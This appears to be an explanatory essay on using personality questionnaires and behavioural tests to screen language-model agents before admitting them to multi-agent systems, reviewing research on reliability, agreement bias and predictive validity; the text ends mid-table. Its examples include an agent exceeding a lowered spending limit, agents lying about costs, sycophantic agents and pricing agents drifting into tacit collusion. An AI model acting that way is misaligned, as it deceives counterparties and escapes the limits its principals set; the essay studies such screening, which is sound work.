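# Personality testing of language-model agents as a gate to multi-agent systems

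## Agents, traits and the decision to let an agent in

A personality test for an AI agent measures how the agent tends to behave, such as how often it bluffs or how readily it gives in under pressure. A few research groups have proposed using these tests as a gate, so that an agent with a bad score cannot freely join or act in a system with other agents. "Personality" here means a measurable tendency in behaviour and implies nothing about inner experience.

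A manufacturer that buys parts through an automated purchasing system might run its own negotiating agent. A supplier might then ask to connect an agent that would trade offers with the manufacturer's agent and post messages to a channel that other suppliers' agents read. Part of this arrangement already exists. In 2022 Walmart began using an automated platform from Pactum to renegotiate supplier contracts that its human negotiators could not have handled one by one, according to *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025). Agents on both sides of a negotiation are less common. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government that consulted companies, found that few of them were deliberately linking agents together in mid-2026.

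The manufacturer did not build the supplier's agent and cannot inspect its design, its configuration or its state while it runs. The manufacturer can only watch what the agent does, so testing the agent before letting it in looks attractive.

### What an agent consists of

A language model on its own produces text. An LLM agent is a language model together with its instructions, tools and memory, acting over several steps towards a goal. The model plans a step, and the software around it carries the step out, such as by sending an offer or looking up a price, then returns the result to the model, which plans again. Several agents that exchange messages or share resources form a multi-agent system. Many copies of one specification can run at once, and Reid and colleagues treat each running copy as a distinct agent because each has its own context.

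Knowing which model a supplier's agent runs on is of limited use to the manufacturer, since two agents on the same model can behave very differently. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) put agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and watched them for a week. Five of the agents ran on the same Google model and differed only in a file that described their personality. Their average post or comment ranged from 9 to 261 words, and their phrases of disagreement ranged from about 3 to about 33 per hundred sentences. The exact gaps deserve some caution because there was only one agent per setting, the tersest agent had instructions to speak rarely, and the count treated every "but" and "however" as disagreement.

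An agent's memory can also change its behavior. In *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, Hagar (2026) had six models answer questions about the 2026 US midterm elections over 3,000 trials, with the search results held fixed. A stored note that the user preferred a certain publisher made that publisher 33 to 39 percentage points more likely to appear among the first three cited sources. A supplier's agent that carries notes from earlier talks with this manufacturer may likewise behave differently from a copy without them.

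An agent's behaviour also depends on the software around the model. Across more than 18,000 runs on four scientific tasks, *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) found that the information given to an agent affected its score more than the choice of model did. Asking an agent to check its work barely changed how often it did so, but giving it a dedicated checking tool changed this substantially. For coding agents, *Same Signal, Different Semantics* (2026) found that the framework around the model usually shaped behaviour more than the model did, although in long exploratory runs the model had the larger influence in 12 of 18 comparisons.

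An unchanged agent can act differently from one run to the next. Models normally choose each next word, or piece of a word, partly at random, and *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains how the agent's loop can amplify a small difference in wording into a different series of actions. A test result therefore applies to one configuration of one agent, and a single run of the test is one sample of its behavior.

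### Traits

A trait is a tendency to behave in a certain way that persists across occasions and situations. *You never narc alone!*, a paper on human personality, repeats an older definition of a trait as "any distinguishable, relatively enduring way in which one individual differs from another".

How enduring is a matter of long dispute, even for people. Human traits are moderately consistent over long periods but vary a good deal from one situation to the next, as *How Stable, Really?* summarises the research. *Subjective Confidence in the Response to Personality Questions* describes the consistency across situations as low or moderate at best, and adds that trait measures nonetheless predict many things in people's lives. Many psychologists now reconcile the two findings by treating a trait as the centre of a spread of behaviour. *Personas Are Not People* (2026) puts this as an equation:

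Y = τ + s(X) + ε

Here Y is what someone does on one occasion, τ is their stable level, s(X) is their response to the situation X, and ε is noise. Say the supplier's agent exaggerates its costs in 10% of its offers on average, and in 25% when it is about to lose the order. The 10% is τ and the extra 15 points are s(X). A test that never puts the agent in danger of losing an order will miss the part the manufacturer most needs to know. The situational part can be large. In one analysis of Reddit users that the same paper cites, 72 to 74% of the variation in 26 trait measures lay within individuals rather than between them, though that figure includes measurement noise.

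Human personality is usually described by the Big Five traits, which *A methodology for creating and validating psychological stories* explains in everyday words. Extraversion is how talkative, assertive and energetic a person is. Agreeableness is how good-natured, cooperative and trustful they are, and conscientiousness is how orderly, responsible and dependable they are. Openness covers curiosity and willingness to entertain new ideas. Neuroticism is the opposite of being calm and hard to upset. Each trait is a continuous scale, and everyone falls somewhere on it.

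The Dark Triad is a set of three traits that psychologists link to harming others. *Associations of HEXACO and dark traits with power and gender harassment* describes Machiavellianism as strategic manipulation with flexible morals, narcissism as grandiosity and a strong desire for admiration, and psychopathy as callousness, little guilt and impulsivity. In people, these traits are associated with workplace bullying and abusive supervision, so they are obvious candidates for screening. This evidence does not establish whether the same terms describe anything similar in a language model.

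It is also unclear which profile a gatekeeper should want. Negotiation researchers have used the Big Five and the Dark Triad, and Vaccaro and Curhan (2026) propose two simpler dimensions, warmth and dominance, in *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*. They cite an older finding that agreeable and extraverted people do worse when two parties divide a fixed sum, but not when both can gain from the deal. They also warn that an agent's outward warmth may not reflect a stable disposition like a human negotiator's.

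### Tendency, capability and permission

An agent's abilities, tendencies and permissions need separate checks. The supplier's agent may be able to infer the manufacturer's highest acceptable price from the pattern of its offers. It may or may not tend to use that knowledge against the manufacturer, and it may or may not have permission to see the order history that would make the inference easy.

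Access-control systems deal only with permission. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, proposes a project on how to identify agents, confirm their identity, and grant and enforce their rights. None of this would show whether an agent with valid credentials will lie about its stock levels. The project's first phase also excludes external agents from untrusted sources, which are the agents at issue in the purchasing case.

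Permission checks also fail, and a personality score can't replace them. Reid and colleagues give the example of a buyer who lets a purchasing agent spend up to $20,000, then lowers the limit to $10,000 during the talks. The agent checked its limit only once, at the start, so it closes the deal above the new limit, and even a very high conscientiousness score would not have prevented this.

It is harder to settle whether an agent's capability or its tendencies matter more. Vaccaro and colleagues had 253 people write instructions for agents, then ran about 120,000 negotiations between them. All the agents used the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, so differences between models did not affect the results. Agents with warm instructions reached agreement more often, while dominant agents took more for themselves in completed deals. By contrast, VPN Central's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in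 Anthropic Marketplace Experiment* reports that in a pilot by the AI company Anthropic, instructions to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on sales or prices, and the quality of the model mattered more. With 186 deals, the pilot could easily have missed a modest effect, so the two results do not contradict each other. But a manufacturer that screens only for temperament could still admit a pleasant agent that negotiates better than the manufacturer's own.

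### Reading a test score

There are two main ways to measure a tendency. A self-report questionnaire is a list of statements, such as "I keep my promises", which the model rates, usually from 1 to 5. In a behavioural test, the tester gives the agent a task and infers the tendency from what it does. For instance, the manufacturer might give the agent a private cost of $80 per part and see whether it tells the other side that the cost is $95. Questionnaires are cheap and easy to compare, but they record what a model writes about itself. Behavioural tests come closer to what the manufacturer cares about, but they cover fewer situations for the same money. Neither kind of measure should be trusted without checking. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) applied both to dozens of models and concluded that the profiles were largely produced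 by the measurement itself.

Most of the evidence on such tests consists of correlations. A correlation, written r, is a number from -1 to 1 that shows how closely two measures rise and fall together. A value near 0 means they have little or no straight-line relationship. In the negotiation contest, the warmth of an agent's instructions correlated at 0.67 with how often the agent expressed gratitude, a strong link. Dominance correlated at -0.41 with subjunctive phrases such as "if we were to", so more dominant agents tended to use fewer of them.

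Reliability is how consistent a test's results are when someone repeats it or compares scores on two halves of its items. Predictive validity is how well a score predicts behaviour outside the test. A test can be reliable without predicting behaviour well. In this invented example, five agents take an honesty questionnaire twice, and the tester then counts their false statements in real negotiations.

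| Agent | Honesty score, first test | Honesty score, second test | False statements per 100 negotiations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.8 | 4.7 | 12 |
| B | 4.4 | 4.5 | 3 |
| C | 4.0 | 4.0 | 9 |
| D | 3.6 | 3.5 | 7 |
| E | 3.2 | 3.3 | 10 |

The two rounds of scores correlate at 0.99, so the questionnaire is highly reliable. However, the first-round scores have a correlation of 0 with the number of false statements. If the manufacturer admits every agent that scores 4.0 or more, it lets in A, B and C, which average 8 false statements per 100 negotiations, and turns away D and E, which average 8.5. The agents it admits include the one with the highest score, which makes the most false statements of the five.

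Poor reliability limits how valid a test can be. In classical test theory, a score cannot correlate with anything more strongly than the square root of its reliability, except by chance in a small sample. A questionnaire with a reliability of 0.49 can therefore have a predictive validity of at most 0.7.

### Admit, stage or isolate

Once the manufacturer has a score, it can admit the agent, stage it or isolate it. An admitted agent participates fully. A staged agent participates in a limited way and under watch. For example, it might be restricted to small orders, need a person to approve each deal, and have no access to the channel that the other suppliers' agents read. Isolating an agent means cutting its links to the others, which amounts to refusal if the agent is still outside.

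Admitting a harmful agent can be expensive to undo because, as Reid and colleagues note, a company cannot reverse a commitment to another organisation on its own. If the manufacturer isolates a harmless agent, it loses a supplier and some price competition, and the supplier loses the business. Staging limits both losses but takes staff time and slows every deal for as long as it lasts.

The parts of such a procedure already exist under other names. Reid and colleagues list shared test environments where several organisations try out their agents together, human review of purchases above a set value, cooling-off periods before a deal becomes final, and automatic suspension of agents whose prices move in step. But those controls respond to what agents do in a trial or a live market, not to a personality score.

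### What a personality gate has to assume

For a personality score to justify any of these three decisions, five claims have to hold.

1. The score repeats. If the manufacturer tests the same agent again next week, or rewords the questions, it gets roughly the same number.
2. The score predicts behaviour. An agent that scores well on honesty makes fewer false statements when it negotiates over real parts.
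3. The behaviour persists after entry. The supplier can rewrite the agent's instructions the day after the test, its memory fills up, and other agents start sending it messages.
4. The behaviour matters in the group. Pricing agents can drift towards high prices by watching one another, without any of them having instructions to collude, and a test of each agent alone might show nothing wrong.
5. The threshold is sensible. The cut-off has to reflect what each kind of mistake costs and how many of the applicants are harmful in the first place.

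Each claim depends on the one before it, so doubts add up quickly. If each had an 80% chance of being true, independently of the rest, all five would hold only about one time in three. But the manufacturer needs stronger evidence for some uses than for others. A score backed by weak evidence may be good enough to decide which agents get a longer trial and still be far too weak to justify turning a supplier away.

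Results may not carry over from one setting to another, as the middle of the chain requires. *Same Signal, Different Semantics* looked at whether coding agents that run tests after changing the code are more likely to solve the task. The link was positive in 50 configurations and negative in 33, and its average was close to zero. If the same holds for negotiation, a sign of good conduct in one supplier's agent could mean little in another's.

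Few systems gate on personality scores. In *PsySafe*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave agents a Dark Triad questionnaire and held back those with dangerous scores until the scores fell below a threshold. MedSentry, a research project on teams of medical agents, screens agents by personality score and isolates those that fail. Research on the milder act of choosing a partner by personality is also new. *Not Birds of a Feather* (2026), which tested whether agents do this when the candidates are equally capable, describes itself as the first experiment of its kind. The evidence on personality gates therefore comes mostly from studies of single links in the chain, many by researchers studying something else, such as which negotiating style wins or whether a model can stand in for a human survey participant.

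## How personality questionnaires are given to language models, and how consistent the answers are

The first link, whether a score repeats, is the easiest to check because it takes only a questionnaire and access to the model. But giving a questionnaire to a language model involves several choices that rarely arise with people, and some of these choices change the score.

### From an inventory to a score

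The tester starts by choosing an inventory, which is a fixed set of statements with a scoring key. Most researchers use one that psychologists wrote for people. The IPIP-NEO has 300 statements, 60 for each of the Big Five traits, and the BFI-2 has 60 in all. Some of these statements, such as "I like to go to parties", fit an agent badly because they presuppose a body and a social life.

The tester can then put each statement in a fresh conversation or all of them in one. Fresh conversations stop earlier answers from influencing later ones. A single conversation is closer to how people fill in a form, but it lets the model match its answers to its earlier ones. This choice made a large difference in a study of psychiatric questionnaires described by The Decoder, in which ChatGPT and Grok often recognised a questionnaire when they received all of it at once.

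The tester can tell the model to answer with a number from 1 to 5 or a letter from A to E. A tester with access to the probabilities the model assigns to each option can instead record the most probable one, without asking for a reply. A manufacturer testing a supplier's agent will rarely have that access.

Since one pass through the inventory may not be typical, testers either repeat it, often 10 to 30 times, or turn off the randomness in the model's choice of words. Turning off the randomness gives less noisy scores but hides how much the agent would vary in use. A program then extracts the rating from each reply. Some replies contain no rating, and the tester must either retry or leave a gap. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) treats these gaps as informative.

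The last step is scoring. Good inventories include negatively worded statements, where agreement means less of the trait. On a scale from 1 to 5, the tester reverses each answer to these statements by subtracting it from 6, then averages all the scores. In this invented agreeableness scale, statements 3 and 4 need reversing.

| Statement | Supplier's agent: answer | Scored as | Model that always agrees: answer | Scored as |
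|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. I go out of my way to help others | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 2. I take people at their word | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 3. I pick fights over small things | 2 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| 4. I look for ways to exploit others | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Average | | 4.5 | | 3.0 |

The model that always agrees scores 3.0, which looks like moderate agreeableness, but it would score 3.0 on any balanced scale, whatever the trait. It would score 5.0 on statements 1 and 2 alone, which would make it look more agreeable than the supplier's agent, and 1.0 on statements 3 and 4 alone. A manufacturer that admits agents scoring above 4.0 would therefore accept or refuse the same model depending on which statements were in the test.

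### How testers check consistency

Cronbach's alpha is the usual measure of whether the items in a scale belong together. For a scale of n items,

α = n/(n − 1) × (1 − Σσᵢ²/σ_T²)

where σᵢ² is the variance of item i across respondents and σ_T² is the variance of their total scores. If the items are unrelated, the variance of the totals equals the sum of the item variances and alpha is 0. If respondents who score high on one item also score high on the others, the totals spread out and alpha approaches 1. Alpha turns negative when the items pull against each other. It also rises with length: 60 items of equal variance with an average correlation of only 0.1 have an alpha of 0.87.

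Test-retest stability is simply the correlation between two rounds of scores, like the 0.99 in the earlier honesty example.

The third check is factor structure. Factor analysis looks for groups of items whose answers vary together. When people take a Big Five inventory, the items form five groups that match the five traits, and within each group, answers to the negatively worded items tend to fall as answers to the positively worded ones rise. If a model's answers group in some other way, a score labelled "agreeableness" may be an average of unrelated things.

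Alpha and factor analysis require respondents whose answers differ, but a single model in its default state gives almost the same answers every time. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, could not run a factor analysis on such answers even after increasing the randomness of the model's output. Researchers therefore either compare many models or have one model answer as many different characters, and this choice explains much of the disagreement between studies.

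### Evidence that the scores are consistent

*Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025) makes the most thorough case for using questionnaires to measure personality in language models. The study tested 18 models. To vary the respondents, it combined 50 short self-descriptions (such as "I like to remodel homes") with 5 ways of introducing a statement and 5 ways of presenting the answer options. This gave 1,250 simulated respondents per model, each of which rated 419 statements one at a time.

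Instruction tuning, which is further training to follow instructions, made the biggest difference to consistency. Tuned models gave far more consistent answers than the untuned models they came from. The average alpha of Flan-PaLM 62B, a tuned Google model, was in the mid to high 0.90s, while for the untuned version it ranged from −0.55 to 0.67 across traits. Among tuned models, larger ones generally did better.

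The researchers also checked whether two Big Five inventories agreed. Scores for the same trait should correlate strongly across the two inventories, and their average correlation should be at least 0.40 higher than the average for different traits.

| Model | Average correlation, same trait | Average gap to different traits |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 0.48 |
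| GPT-4o mini | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.84 | 0.28 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Llama 2 70B, untuned | 0.00 | −0.02 |

In the larger tuned models, the scores also correlated with scores on related questionnaires much as they do in people. For example, higher agreeableness correlated with lower self-reported aggression. But because both sets of scores came from questionnaires, these correlations could come from a model's knowledge of how such answers usually fit together.

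Serapio-García and colleagues also tested whether instructions could change a model's scores. They told models to show each trait at one of nine levels, using phrases such as "extremely talkative" or "a bit silent". In 11 of the 12 models tested, the requested level and the resulting score had an average rank correlation of at least 0.80. A supplier could therefore raise its agent's agreeableness score by adding a line of adjectives to the instructions.

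In the newest supporting study, published in *Scientific Reports* in November 2026, Sophie Körner and colleagues at Johannes Gutenberg University Mainz gave seven models and 70 people questionnaires on the Big Five, self-esteem and narcissism. Nautilus' *We Attribute Personalities to Chatbots, Even When We Know Better* (2026) reports that the models rated themselves as more agreeable, more conscientious and less neurotic than the people rated themselves. The researchers tested each model ten times and found fairly constant profiles, according to Mediafax's *Ce personalitate cred că au chatboții AI?*.

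When the test was repeated a day later, the correlation for the Big Five was 0.88, which Asharq Al-Awsat's *هل يمتلك الذكاء الاصطناعي شخصية؟* describes as comparable to the usual figure for people. However, Nautilus mentions only one chatbot in the repeat. If only one was retested, the 0.88 shows that its pattern of answers held overnight, but not whether the test would rank seven models in the same order twice, which is closer to what a gatekeeper comparing applicants needs to know. Asharq Al-Awsat also notes that the models differed more clearly in the questionnaires than in ratings of texts they wrote about themselves, so part of the profile may come from the questionnaire format.

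*Personality testing of large language models*, an older and less favourable study, examined how stable personality scores are over time. Scimex's *Do chatbots have distinct, reliable personalities?* reports that the study tested seven models twice, and that Llama 3 and GPT-4o were more consistent than GPT-4 and Gemini.

### Agreement bias and missing factors

To look for the always-agreeing pattern, Sühr and colleagues gave three models a 50-item inventory and compared the answers with those of about a million people. They measured agreement bias as the average score on positive items minus the average reversed score on negative items. This difference is 0 for a consistent respondent and 4 for the always-agreeing model in the table above. People averaged close to 0, GPT-4 scored 0.6, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 each scored 1.5. GPT-4's result could be chance, since about one person in nine shows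 at least as much bias.

Each model then filled in the BFI-2 a hundred times in each of several set-ups, mostly while playing different characters. The items never fell cleanly into the five expected groups. GPT-4 separated positive from negative items to a limited degree, and the other two models did worse.

All three of those models are now obsolete, so it matters whether newer ones behave in the same way. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff tested 56 models in spring 2026, including versions of GPT-5.4, Claude and Grok 4.2. They describe each answer with an equation:

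x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε

Here m is the midpoint of the scale, θ is the respondent's trait level, b is their bias towards one end of the scale, and ε is noise. The key k is +1 for a positive item and −1 for a negative one. The trait therefore shifts answers to positive and negative items in opposite directions, while the bias shifts both in the same direction.

If respondents differ mainly in how neurotic they are, those who agree more with statements like "I worry about things" will agree less with statements like "I keep my cool", so agreement with the two kinds of statement will be negatively correlated. The correlation was −0.82 among 20,993 people and +0.68 among the 56 models. Across the five traits, bias accounted for 81 to 90% of the differences between models, compared with 9 to 16% of those between people.

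Bias can also produce a high alpha. On scales with few or no reversed items, the models' alphas ranged from 0.85 to 0.96, which psychologists would normally consider very good. On balanced scales, the average correlation between items fell to about zero, and one behavioural task had an alpha of −0.52. Meyer and colleagues varied the order of the answer options, whether they used fresh or shared conversations, and how they extracted answers, and the pattern held in every combination. Some models leaned towards the high end of the scale and others towards the low end, so a general tendency to agree can't fully explain the pattern.

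Among the open-weight models, bias fell only slightly as model size increased, and the decrease was not significant for any trait. The ten proprietary models had an average bias of 0.23, compared with 0.48 for the open-weight models and 0.09 for the average person. The headline percentages come mostly from open-weight models, so they probably overstate the problem for a supplier's agent that runs on a proprietary model. Ten proprietary models are too few to say by how much.

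These results seem to contradict the high alphas that Serapio-García and colleagues found, because both teams used the IPIP-NEO, which is nearly balanced. The most likely explanation is that the teams compared different things. Serapio-García's team compared one model with itself under 1,250 prompts. An alpha above 0.90 on a balanced inventory would be hard to get if bias drove the differences between those prompts, so large tuned models seem to answer consistently with the character they are given. Meyer's team compared models that were given no character. Those models may differ so little in their traits that bias causes most of the differences in their answers.

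Suppliers' agents fall in between, since they run on different models and have different instructions. Those instructions might make the agents differ enough for a balanced questionnaire to tell them apart, but neither study tested this.

### Wording, language and answer format

A score that stays the same when a test is repeated may still change when the test's form changes. Researchers at the University of Science and Technology of China gave five chatbots the BFI-2 in English and Mandarin, 30 times per language. Digital Trends' *New study finds chatbots exhibit different personality traits across languages* reports that answers were generally stable within a language but shifted between languages. The shifts it quotes are small. GPT-4o's open-mindedness score went from 4.74 in English to 4.81 in Mandarin, and DeepSeek-V3's went from 4.83 to 4.81. Changes of that size would matter only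 for an agent very near the cut-off, but they erase DeepSeek-V3's lead over GPT-4o.

*Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* similarly found that repeated runs carried stable information about which model was answering, but the strength of that information depended on the trait, the language and the response format.

In these examples, the choice of statements affects the results more than translation does. When Meyer and colleagues scored the same models separately on positive and negative items, the two profiles differed substantially, even for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus. The gap was wider for attitudes to risk than for the Big Five, so a gate meant to screen out reckless agents would rely on the less consistent measure. The Big Five results may be more consistent because the training data contains more about personality tests.

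### Attempts to repair the format

Forced-choice questions remove the option of agreeing with everything. The tester pairs two statements that sound equally good, such as "I keep my promises" and "I help others without being asked", and the model must pick the one that describes it better. This also makes it harder to give only flattering answers. But a model may favour whichever option has the label A, so the tester has to present each pair in both orders. With simple scoring, each choice adds a point to one trait and withholds it from another, so the scores show only which of an agent's traits are stronger. An agent that is both very honest and very helpful can therefore get the same scores as one that is neither, which is a drawback for a gate.

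Scenario questions ask for a decision instead of a self-description. In *ActTraitBench* (Yang, Miao and colleagues, 2026), a respondent reads a short situation, answers with a number from 0 to 99, such as how many points to share, and then explains the choice in about 50 words. A language model rates the answer for the trait being tested. The researchers first tried the scenarios on people and kept 11 whose ratings correlated with the same people's questionnaire scores.

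That is more checking than most scenario tests get, but the links were modest, from 0.21 for trust to 0.54 for productiveness. The team also rewrote failed scenarios and retested them over three rounds, which made it more likely that some results were significant by chance. A scenario that tracks a trait in people also may not track it in a model. Writing items specifically for language models has not resolved this either. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Does Not Predict LLM Behavior* (Contreras, 2026) combined 240 rating items with 60 scenarios.

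An easier method is to keep the old statements and reverse the answer scale on half of them, so that 5 sometimes means "strongly disagree". Meyer and colleagues propose this but have not tested it. Until someone does, the safest option is an inventory with equal numbers of positive and negative items, with the two halves scored separately. A large gap between the two scores suggests that the average means little.

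### What a stable score establishes

Models can easily give stable answers for reasons unrelated to personality. Five of the 56 models gave the same number to all 300 IPIP-NEO statements. In that set-up, each would pass a test-retest check perfectly, even though its answers contain no information about its traits. The other models' biases were also stable, so repeating a questionnaire does not remove them.

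A score that repeats across balanced items, rewordings and languages would be better evidence of a real pattern in how the model describes itself. But training may have rewarded that pattern because it sounds good, and Serapio-García and colleagues caution that consistent answers about agreeableness do not necessarily mean the model tends to behave agreeably.

Stable answers may be more useful for recognising an agent than for judging it. If a model's answers identify it fairly well within one language, the manufacturer could repeat the same questionnaire every month and look for a sudden change. A change might mean that the supplier had switched models or rewritten the instructions, and would be a reason to test the agent again. The scores would not need to measure honesty or agreeableness, because the manufacturer would only be comparing the agent with its own earlier answers.

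## Whether questionnaire scores predict what a model does

A repeatable score is useful for a gate only if it predicts behaviour. Several research groups have given models both a questionnaire and a task that should bring out the same trait. The scores mostly failed to predict behaviour in the task, although questions about one specific act predicted it better than questions about broad traits.

### Broad traits and single tasks

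Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave 12 instruction-tuned models a Big Five questionnaire and a questionnaire on self-control. The models ranged from a small Qwen with 1.5 billion parameters to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each model also did tasks that the researchers adapted from psychology experiments:

- Card game: the model chooses how many of 32 cards to turn over. Good cards earn points and bad ones lose them, so turning over more cards is riskier.
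- Implicit bias: the model pairs words for two social groups, such as typically White and typically Black names, with words like "good" and "bad".
- Honesty: the model answers factual questions, says how confident it is, and rates its confidence again on review.
- Sycophancy: the model answers a moral dilemma, then sees it again with a user's opposing opinion. The score is how often it changes its answer.

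"Honesty" has a narrow meaning here. A supplier's agent could judge its own confidence well and still lie about its costs.

The researchers ran each task 27 times per model, varying the system prompt, the random seed and the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. They used research on people to predict whether each trait would increase or decrease each behaviour. Agreeable people, for example, give in to others more readily. About 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and 52% of those were in the predicted direction, compared with 50% expected by chance. Some large models did better. Counting all links, significant or not, 68% were in the predicted direction for GPT-4o and 82% for Qwen3 235B, but only the Qwen result was clearly above chance.

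Chance alone would rarely make a quarter of the links statistically significant, so scores and behaviour may be somewhat related. But this is little help to someone deciding which agents to admit, who can't tell in advance whether a high agreeableness score means that an agent gives in more often or less.

Han and colleagues also told the models to be agreeable. This raised the models' agreeableness scores sharply but affected their sycophancy far less, and the effect on sycophancy depended on how the instruction was worded. Telling the models to show self-control raised their self-control scores but did not reliably change how many cards they turned over.

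The poor results of this test might reflect the limits of the Big Five more than anything about language models. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, point out that even in people, broad traits rarely correlate above about 0.20 with a specific behaviour. With only 27 runs of each model, the test would usually miss a correlation of 0.20 in any one model.

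### Asking about the behaviour itself

To test this, Kocielnik and colleagues used the Theory of Planned Behavior. In this psychological theory, people's behaviour follows from their intentions, which follow from their attitude to the act, the social pressure they feel and how much control they think they have. Questionnaires based on it name the act and the setting, as in "When making risky decisions in this card game, I intend to flip cards carefully". In people, stated intentions correlate with behaviour at about 0.47.

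The researchers compared these specific items with the Big Five in 11 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, using the same four tasks. For each task, they wrote two versions of the specific items, each about a different policy. For sycophancy, one version was about relying on one's own judgement and the other was about deferring when uncertain. They then correlated each model's support for a policy with how closely its behaviour followed that policy. With 27 settings and two policies, each model gave about 54 pairs of scores per task. The prompts contained no instruction to be consistent.

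When the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, the specific items had an average correlation of 0.40 with behaviour on the card, honesty and sycophancy tasks, which is within the human range. The best Big Five trait had a correlation of only 0.06 or 0.07 with behaviour on each of these tasks. Across all four tasks, only 3 of 88 correlations between a Big Five trait and behaviour were significant, and 2 of those were contrary to expectation.

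The researchers then put the questionnaire and the task in separate conversations, with the same settings.

| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Card game | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

The sycophancy result did not hold because the questionnaire had been changing the models' behaviour. With no questionnaire in the conversation, the models gave in to the user 55% of the time. This fell to 43% after items about deferring and to almost zero after items about independent judgement. Even the Big Five questionnaire, which mentions no policy, lowered the rate to 17%. But it also raised the average number of cards turned over from 8.9 to 13.2, so answering questions about itself doesn't always make a model more careful.

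A gatekeeper therefore needs the figures from separate conversations. The supplier's agent will normally negotiate without a completed questionnaire in its context. If the manufacturer gives the agent a questionnaire and then tests it in the same conversation, the agent may negotiate firmly in the test but give way as soon as real talks begin. Kocielnik and colleagues warn that this misuse of questionnaires could produce misleading safety certifications.

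The honesty result also held for only some models, although the correlation averaged 0.53. Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.3 70B had correlations between 0.86 and 0.97, while seven other models had correlations of 0.15 or less. Across all the tasks, only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B still showed a clear positive correlation in separate conversations. Qwen3 235B's correlation fell from 0.72 in the same conversation to −0.14 in separate ones.

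The manufacturer would therefore have to check even a well-written questionnaire against behaviour on the supplier's particular model before relying on it. That check would involve running the behavioural test that the questionnaire was supposed to replace. It might still be worthwhile if many suppliers used the same model with different instructions, because these correlations describe differences between settings of one model.

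On implicit bias, the models that most strongly endorsed unbiased sorting in a given setting tended to produce more stereotyped pairings. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that safety training changed the models' statements about bias more than their associations, though this explanation is tentative. When they compared matched runs under the two policies, the link was weakly positive, at 0.16.

### Personas

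Varying the temperature and the seed may be a poor way to create different respondents. Without personas, openness scores from two conversations with the same settings correlated at only 0.01, so Big Five scores had almost no chance of predicting the model's behavior in this part of the test.

Kocielnik and colleagues therefore also had each model play 30 characters, such as a former Olympic discus thrower and a bus driver who dislikes gossipy politicians. The correlation between openness scores in the two conversations rose to 0.61, but the Big Five still had no reliable link to behaviour. The specific items predicted behaviour no better than before. In separate conversations, their correlation with behaviour was 0.09 for sycophancy and 0.38 for honesty, and none of the nine models that had lost the link regained it.

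Personas can affect behaviour when they describe traits relevant to the task. Being a discus thrower has no obvious bearing on how many cards to turn over. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Llama 3.3 70B personas that described an attitude to risk and an intention to seek or avoid it. The agents then searched for rewards along a nine-step scale, where higher steps offered larger rewards but a greater risk of attack. The average choice was 3.1 for the cautious persona, 4.5 for the neutral one and 7.2 for the risky one. This fits the earlier negotiation contest, where instructions to be warm or dominant changed how agents bargained.

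This was one model, one of the two that had stayed consistent across conversations in the work of Kocielnik and colleagues. Okada and colleagues also had the agents divide the credit or blame between themselves and a partner after each joint decision. This split had little to do with how much weight the agents gave the partner's interests when choosing, and the researchers caution against relying on such reports for oversight.

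### Comparing one model with another

Most of the correlations so far compare a model with itself under different settings. A manufacturer choosing between suppliers whose agents run on different models needs to know whether the model with the better score also behaves better. Kocielnik and colleagues have some evidence on this from the same-conversation tests, but it rests on only 11 models. One of seven links between specific items and behaviour was significant, as were two of eight Big Five links. Models that scored higher on neuroticism took fewer risks, as expected, but models that scored higher on openness unexpectedly showed more implicit bias.

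Contreras (2026) made a more direct comparison in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*. The instrument's 300 items concern known language-model behaviours, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers nobody asked for. Contreras gave every item 30 times to each of 25 models from 17 developers, using a fresh conversation each time. Factor analysis of the 240 rating items produced five traits. Responsiveness is how far a model adapts to the user and engages with the request. Deference covers staying within the request and withholding judgement, and guardedness covers caution and refusal of ambiguous requests. Boldness covers originality and strong opinions, and verbosity covers unrequested additions such as preambles and offers of further help.

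The questionnaire did very well on the usual internal checks. Each trait had an alpha of at least 0.93, and the models' scores hardly changed between runs.

To measure behaviour, Contreras wrote 20 ordinary user requests and collected five replies to each from every model, 2,500 in all. A group of 151 people rated 300 of these replies on the five traits. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each rated every reply except those from its own developer's models.

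| Trait | Questionnaire and human ratings | Same, corrected for unreliability | Questionnaire and LLM judges | Human ratings and LLM judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
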